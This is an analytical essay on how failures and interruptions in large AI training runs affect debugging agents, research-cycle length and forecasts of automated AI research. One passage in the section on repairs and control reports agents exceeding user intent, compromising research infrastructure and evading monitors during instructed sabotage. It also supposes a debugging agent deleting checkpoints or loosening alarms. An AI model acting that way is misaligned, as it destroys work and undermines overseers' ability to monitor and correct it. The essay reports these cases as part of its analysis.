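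These results apply only partly to training. In an online service, engineers can often undo the latest change or move users to working servers, and the error rate soon shows whether that helped. Meta also has thousands of service incidents a year to learn from. In a training run, going back to an earlier state means repeating work, and a bad change may not affect the loss until days later.

Training is easier to debug than an online service in other ways, because no users are changing the load and engineers can often replay the same data from a saved state. An agent that can find a broken server in an online service could probably find a broken machine in a training job, but it is less clear whether the agent could explain why the loss has begun to rise.

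### OpenAI-Proof Q&A and its replacement

OpenAI-Proof Q&A was an OpenAI test made up of 20 research and engineering problems from inside the company. Each problem had delayed a major project by at least a day and had taken a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve, which is where the test got its name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), some of the problems had affected the outcome of large training runs.

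The model received the relevant code and records from the original runs and had to explain the cause of a problem, such as an unexpected drop in performance, a strange training metric or a subtle bug. The score was how often a single attempt was correct.

As of March 2026, GPT-5.2-Codex had the best score, 8.33%. One attempt at each of the 20 problems would give a multiple of 5%, so this must be an average over repeated attempts, perhaps three per problem with five of the 60 correct. GPT-5.5 reportedly scored 1.7%, which would be one correct out of 60. A difference that small could be chance, so it doesn't show that the newer model was worse at debugging.

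GPT-5.5 appears to have been the last model to take the test. OpenAI dropped the test in July 2026 after a review found that some of the problems were unsolvable under the test conditions (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). The old scores therefore understate what the models could do, but OpenAI doesn't say how many problems were unsolvable. Even if half were, the best model would have solved only about one in six of the rest.

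The replacement uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 78.05% for the model, equivalent to fixing 32 of the 41. With so few bugs, the model's true success rate on similar ones could be from about 63% to 88%. The score is below the level OpenAI associates with "High" capability in AI self-improvement, which it defines as equivalent to a strong mid-career research engineer.

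The 8% and 78% scores come from tests with different problems, so the rise between them doesn't measure progress. Every problem in the old test had delayed a major project by at least a day, while some in the new one took only hours to fix. Results on the new test alone are better evidence that models are improving at this work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did meaningfully better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which in turn beat GPT-5.5.

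Both tests also use past problems that people had already solved. During a live run, an agent has to decide which measurements to collect, and each extra test may leave thousands of chips idle. OpenAI similarly cautions that success on another of its tests, in which a model speeds up the training of a small language model on one GPU, doesn't show that the model can operate the largest pretraining runs.

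An agent that scores about 80% could save a large or modest amount of time, depending on which faults it fails to solve. Suppose ten difficult faults in a run take engineers 240 hours in total to diagnose, and an agent can solve eight of them in an hour each.

| Time engineers need | Total without the agent | Total with the agent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours for every fault | 240 hours | 56 hours | 77% |
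| 10 hours for eight faults, 80 hours for two | 240 hours | 168 hours | 30% |

The second row assumes the agent fails on the two hardest faults, which seems more realistic. Neither row includes time lost to wrong diagnoses. The agent would also save fewer calendar days if the run could continue on other machines while engineers investigated.

### Repairs, confirmation, rare faults and control

If a chip breaks and a spare machine is available, the run can resume without waiting for the repair. An agent can help by identifying the faulty machine on the first try. It can't do much about a power failure that takes down the whole site, or about a shared hardware defect that affects more machines than the team has spares.

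Some fixes need further training to confirm them. If a fault strikes at random, once every $\tau$ hours on average, a useless fix can still seem to work for a while. The chance that the fault stays away for $t$ hours by luck is

$$P = e^{-t/\tau}$$

This falls to 5% when $t$ is about three times $\tau$. A team would have to wait 18 hours to be reasonably sure that it had fixed a hang that used to occur every six hours, and six days for one that used to occur every two days. An agent would have to wait just as long, even if it found the cause in a minute.

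But most of that waiting doesn't delay the run, because training progresses in the meantime. If the fix doesn't work, the run stops again and the team tries something else. A team can also test several fixes at once on other machines, which uses more chip-hours but takes fewer days, if the fault also appears in smaller jobs. The delay is greater when a change seems to fix a loss spike but slowly damages the model, because the team may have to discard everything trained after the change.

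Agents have few examples of rare faults to learn from. Lablup recorded only 17 hardware failures in 55 days, and a laboratory may see a particular combination of new chip, compiler and model only once. Liu and colleagues argue, however, that an agent can use the evidence to investigate code it has never seen, without a rule for each kind of fault. Teams can also add what they learn from each incident to the agent's instructions, as Meta and AMD do.

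This reply is more convincing for software than for hardware. An agent can read the code that contains a bug, but to find a chip that occasionally returns a wrong number it has to rely on tests, and the fault may not appear while they run. Palcuie's experience also suggests that written instructions are more reliable at preventing mistakes people have already noticed than at improving the agent's judgement.

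The risk of letting an agent change a costly run may be the hardest to reduce. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions beyond what the user intended, although this was still uncommon. A debugging agent that behaved this way might delete a checkpoint or loosen an alarm to keep a run going.

Misbehaving agents have already delayed training. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Axios describes the models responsible as being in testing, so they were not agents assigned to debug training. Still, the pause was more than twice as long as the total time the Llama 3 run lost in 54 days.

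A delay like this doesn't have to leave many chips idle. In August, OpenAI further restricted work on Astra because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

Newer models may be safer to use. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage, so fewer warnings don't prove that it is safer.

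Limiting what an agent can do is more dependable. AMD's agent can read logs and measurements but has no access to the system that starts and stops jobs. At Meta, Mitra's team gives its agent more freedom only after the agent has proved reliable with less. The agent still mostly gives advice, but the team is just beginning to let it take low-risk, reversible actions under supervision during business hours.

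For a training run, reversible actions could include restarting from the latest checkpoint, replacing a suspect machine, or trying an older checkpoint while keeping the newer ones. A person could still decide on changes to the learning rate, the data or the code. If three faults in 54 days needed such a decision and each decision took 15 minutes, the run would lose 45 minutes. That estimate depends on someone being awake to answer. If approval were available only during business hours, a single fault on a Friday evening could stop the run for the whole weekend.

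## What the delay means for the pace of automated AI research

A weekend is a short wait for human researchers. Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), picture AI researchers that think 30 times as fast as people. They could do two months' work in a weekend, so a stopped run might seem far more costly once they do most of the research. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) The argument that interruptions will hold back automated AI research goes like this:

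1. Better AI systems need large training runs.
2. The steps of a run have to happen one after another, so a run takes calendar time that extra researchers can't remove.
3. Interruptions add to that time.
4. Faster or more numerous AI researchers can't eliminate all of the added time.
5. As the rest of the research cycle speeds up, interruptions therefore take a growing share of it.

The first four premises are all at least partly true. Whether the fifth follows depends on how much of the lost time is thinking time.

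### A research cycle with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one cycle of AI research takes 100 days: 60 days of useful training, 7 days of interruptions, and 33 days of thinking, in which researchers plan the next model, write code and study results. AI systems then take over the thinking and do it ten times as fast.

| Case | Training | Interruptions | Thinking | Whole cycle | Interruptions as a share |
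|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 60 | 7 | 33 | 100 days | 7% |
| Thinking ten times faster | 60 | 7 | 3.3 | 70.3 days | 10% |
| The same, if 4 of the 7 lost days were diagnosis and also speed up | 60 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 66.7 days | 5% |
| The same, with perfect reliability | 60 | 0 | 3.3 | 63.3 days | 0% |

If the thinking part of the cycle goes ten times faster, the whole cycle goes only about 1.4 times faster, because training takes as long as before. Interruptions still take the same number of days, so their share of the cycle rises from 7% to 10%. But if four of those days were spent on diagnosis, which would also go ten times faster, the share would fall to 5%.

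So the fifth premise needs a condition. The share grows only if thinking makes up a smaller part of the interruptions than of the rest of the cycle:

$$\frac{\text{diagnosis}}{\text{all interruptions}} < \frac{\text{research thinking}}{\text{training} + \text{research thinking}}$$

The right-hand side here is 33/93, or 35%, so the share grows if diagnosis takes less than about 2.5 of the 7 lost days. This condition does not depend on how fast the researchers become.

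A team that recovers from failures mostly by hand, as Meta's did with OPT-175B, loses a lot of thinking time, so automating research would probably reduce the share of its research cycle lost to interruptions. A team whose software already handles nearly every failure loses mostly machine time, so the share lost to interruptions would grow, though from a low level.

The largest laboratories are probably closer to the second case. Salpekar and colleagues describe a Meta program that finds the server responsible for a hang. They tested it by causing about 1,500 failures in jobs on hundreds of GPUs, and it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Each analysis takes less than five seconds, even on 32,000 GPUs. Meta's engineers took between several hours and several days to trace numerical errors and silent corruption. Most of that tracing can't have held up the job, because the job lost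 only two to four days in about ten weeks.

Perfect reliability would cut the cycle from 66.7 days to 63.3, so the laboratory would complete 5.8 cycles a year instead of 5.5, a gain of about 5%. If diagnosis didn't speed up at all, the gain would be 11%. To gain more, the laboratory would have to shorten the training itself.

The example also assumes that research and training happen one after the other. But researchers can work on the next model while the current one trains, and a lost day of training then causes no delay as long as the research takes longer than the run. In early 2025, frontier runs took about three months, while one to two years passed between frontier models, so there was often some slack. Faster research would use up that slack, and each further lost day of training would then delay the next model by a day.

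### Serial depth and generation time

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the most direct support for the second premise. Economic models of automated research usually assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. Engineers at a robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many there are, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

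Coordination is one limit on AI research, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work and can combine their results. Using a model, Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that 30 times as many researchers would make software progress 2.8 times faster, while researchers who think 30 times as fast would make it 5.5 times faster.

The other limit is serial depth, meaning that some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More computing power allows more experiments at once, but in Trammell's view only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. This is slightly too strong for a training run, which extra chips do shorten until the batch gets too large to help. Better reliability, like a faster chip, shortens each experiment.

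Trammell says these limits may or may not slow AI progress, depending on how quickly laboratories improve "parallelization technology", the tools that let more researchers and chips work usefully at the same time. Progress can accelerate as the usual models predict if those tools keep pace with the growth in research effort, but if they fall far enough behind, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. Hardly anyone has measured which outcome is more likely.

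The philosopher Toby Ord reaches a related conclusion mathematically in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Ord uses the term generation time for one trip round the feedback loop, from an AI system to the better system that it helps to build. If the $n$th trip takes $T_n$, the first $n$ trips take

$$t_n = T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_n$$

If every trip takes at least some minimum time, $T_{\min}$, then at most $t/T_{\min}$ trips fit into a period $t$. Each trip adds a finite amount, so capability can grow extremely fast, but it can't reach infinity by a fixed date the way it does in some economic models. If each trip instead took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into a finite period, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on add up to only 1. Even a constant gain per trip would then add up without limit.

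Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. If they settle at a minimum and each cycle multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential. Interruptions would slow that growth only slightly. Suppose every cycle in the invented example doubles capability. A year of 66.7-day cycles multiplies it by 44, and a year of 63.3-day cycles by 54. The slower laboratory reaches the 54-fold level about 20 days after the faster one.

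Neither Trammell's article nor Ord's paper discusses hardware failures or restarts. Ord mentions mean time between failures, but as a measure of how long an AI system works without making a mistake. Ord suggests that governments might require frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### Whether training runs will get shorter

Eth and Davidson doubt that long training runs would hold back progress permanently. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they consider AI systems that improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Some of these improvements don't require a long training run. A laboratory can write better prompts, fine-tune a model briefly, or improve its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps.

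Small experiments can also replace some large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A lab can also use part of any efficiency gain to finish training sooner. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a run could take a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute.

These objections weaken the first premise but don't refute it. Ord accepts that a scaffold can improve within seconds, but expects such gains to run out quickly if the model inside it stays the same. Ideas that help small models sometimes fail in large ones, so researchers still need to run some experiments near full size. Some faults also appear only at scale, as Solar Open's storage overload did.

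In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson estimates that retraining would make AI progress take about 20% longer to accelerate. Without retraining, AI software has to double in quality about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double a sixth time, because the laboratory uses the extra doubling to halve the length of its training runs.

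The delay is much longer in a simple spreadsheet model in which AI takes over research suddenly while training runs still last 100 days. Modelled capability goes to infinity after 16 months instead of 5, or after 10 months if the first run lasts 30 days.

Neither calculation includes interruptions, but the spreadsheet gives a rough idea of their effect. Cutting 70 days from the first run saves six months, or about two and a half days for each day cut. At that rate, five lost days would add nearly two weeks to a 16-month process.

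Including retraining in one version of Davidson and Houlden's larger model barely changes the results. The chance of making at least three years of AI progress in one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough.

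The Forethought papers consider training time but not interruptions. This is reasonable as long as interruptions take a steady share of each run, because Davidson's typical run length of three months is calendar time and already includes them. Leaving them out would make the forecasts wrong only if that share changed a lot.

Davidson also makes a more doubtful assumption, that a run needing half as much computation can finish in half the time. This is true only if all the chips can still share the smaller job efficiently. If they can't, Davidson warns, retraining could slow progress much more. Epoch AI estimates that moving data between chips will limit training beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, and that there is a "latency wall" at about 2 × 10³¹. Much larger batches might overcome both limits.

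So far, frontier runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs. Automated research could reverse this trend. A team that wants the best possible model by a fixed date has to choose when to start training. If it starts later, it can use better algorithms and chips, but it has less time to train. If the two together improve at a rate $g$, the effective computation in a run of length $L$ is proportional to

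$$L\,e^{-gL}$$

which is largest when $L = 1/g$. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35. Then $g = \ln 3 + \ln 1.35 = 1.4$ a year, and the best length is 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's own central estimate. If AI researchers made algorithms improve eight times as fast, the median initial speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's model, the best length would be about 40 days.

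### Fewer failures in small runs, more in large clusters

How a laboratory shortens its runs matters for the fifth premise. The run in the invented example has 60 days of useful training and 3.4 days of interruptions. If better algorithms halve the computation needed and the chips stay the same, the number of failures also halves, and the run takes 30 days of training plus 1.7 days of interruptions. If the laboratory instead doubles the number of chips, the number of failures stays the same, so the run takes 30 days of training plus 3.4 days of interruptions, and interruptions rise from 5% of its length to 10%. Eth and Davidson's scenario keeps the stock of chips fixed, so it is closer to the first case.

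Small experiments hardly suffer from failures at all. Epoch AI gives a formula for the average time needed to finish a piece of work that has to begin again after every failure:

$$\text{average time} = \frac{e^{\lambda t} - 1}{\lambda}$$

Here $t$ is the time the work takes without failures, and $\lambda$ is the failure rate of the whole job. The table applies the formula to a 12-hour experiment that saves no checkpoints, at a rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours.

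| GPUs | Chance of at least one failure | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.5% | 12.1 hours |
| 1,024 | 22% | 13.6 hours |
| 16,384 | 98% | 6.4 days |

Small experiments can still delay research if the researchers need every result before they can plan the next round. With 100 experiments on 64 GPUs each, the chance that at least one fails is 78%, and repeating a failed experiment takes up to another 12 hours. Researchers lose almost no time if they can plan the next round with 99 results.

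New chips can increase the time lost to failures. *SIGMA* reports that its new accelerator at first had about seven times Llama 3's rate of interruptions. At that rate, the three days of machine time lost in the example would become 21 if such failures caused all of the loss. If automated AI researchers also speed up chip design, laboratories might use more of their hardware in this unreliable early phase.

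Lower precision involves a similar trade-off. Calculating with fewer digits makes each step faster, but rounding errors can ruin a run late in training. Suppose lower precision cut the 60 training days to 40 (again an invented number). It would save time on average unless more than a third of runs failed at the very end and the team had to repeat them at the old precision. A laboratory in a hurry might well accept that risk and would then see more failed runs, even though its average cycle was shorter.

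Clusters are also growing, but recovery has improved as they have grown. Most published figures for the productive share of large runs at well-equipped laboratories have stayed between 90% and 97%. AI researchers could keep improving recovery between runs, as Reflection AI's engineers did. The fourth premise is therefore right about any single interruption, but the three days of machine time in the example are not a fixed minimum.

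### Buying back days with extra chips

Keeping spare machines is the most efficient way to reduce lost time. A run on 100,000 GPUs might stop 29 times a day. If each stop included a five-minute wait for a replacement, waiting alone would take 2.4 hours a day. Holding 1% of the GPUs in reserve reduces progress by the equivalent of only about 14 minutes a day. Epoch AI adds that the spares can meanwhile run low-priority jobs that stop when the main run needs the machines.

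Duplicating the whole computation takes far more computing capacity. If two groups of chips each do all of the work, either group can fail without stopping the run, but a cluster of fixed size makes only half as much progress. In the example, the 60 days of useful training would take 120 days, and the duplication would save at most 7 days.

*SPARe* proposes a cheaper form of duplication. In one example, nine groups of chips share a batch that the software has divided into nine parts. Each group has a list of three parts, and every part comes first on one list, second on another and third on yet another. The method works like this:

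1. While all the groups are healthy, each computes only the first part on its list.
2. If a group fails, the others also compute the second part on their lists, which recovers the missing part.
3. After another failure, the software reorders the lists, if necessary, so that two parts per group are still enough.
4. The run needs a full restart only when all the groups that hold a particular part have failed.

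Even with 20 copies of each part, each group computes only two to three parts per step on average. That is two to three times the normal amount of work, so it is worthwhile only if the run would otherwise spend less than a third to a half of its time training. *SPARe* is meant for such conditions. It projects that a run on 600,000 GPUs would have a failure every five minutes and that restarts could take more than an hour.

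In simulations of a cluster that size, *SPARe* cut training time by 40 to 50% compared with full duplication. It would be more useful to compare it with the elastic systems at Google and Meta, which lose less than a tenth of their throughput while one copy of the model is out. The main advantage of *SPARe* over these systems is that every step still uses the full batch.

Teams have little evidence for choosing between such methods. According to *FailBench* (2026), no published study had compared them on the same cluster with the same failures across different ways of dividing up the training. *FailBench* sets out to do this for eight methods and seven ways of dividing up the training.

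Extra chips cost money and also slow research, because researchers could have used them for experiments. The slowdown seems small. At the median settings of Davidson and Houlden's model, having 5% less computing power for experiments slows software progress by roughly 1.5 to 2.5%.

A laboratory could also split its chips between two separate runs, in case one goes wrong. This is less wasteful if the original run used more chips than it could use efficiently. With a batch four times the critical size, halving the chips and the batch leaves 83% of the progress per step, so 60 days of training become 72. But the 12 extra days per cycle exceed the time lost to all the interruptions in the example, and a bug in the runs' shared code would ruin both.

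### How one fresh start changes the sum

A bug like that can delay a run more than all other interruptions combined. If researchers discover it 20 days into the run and have to restart from step zero, the cycle grows from 66.7 days to 86.7, which cancels 20 of the 33.3 days that faster thinking had saved. All the other interruptions together take 3.4 days per cycle, so one such restart every six cycles would roughly double the total time lost. Even a flaw found as early in the run as SmolLM3's would add more than five days to this cycle.

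AI researchers could therefore save more time by finding such flaws early than by making restarts faster. Finding this one on day 2 instead of day 20 would save 18 days, more than perfect reliability would save in five cycles.

Starting over would lose less time if algorithms were improving quickly, because the new run could use whatever the researchers had discovered in the meantime. Algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, 20 days of progress would shorten the repeated run from 60 days to between 56 and 57. In Davidson's spreadsheet model, algorithms become twice as efficient every month. At that pace, the second run would need 38 days to produce an equally good model and would finish two days before the first one would have. If improvements tested in small experiments also worked at full size, the laboratory would then have had a reason to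 restart even without the bug.
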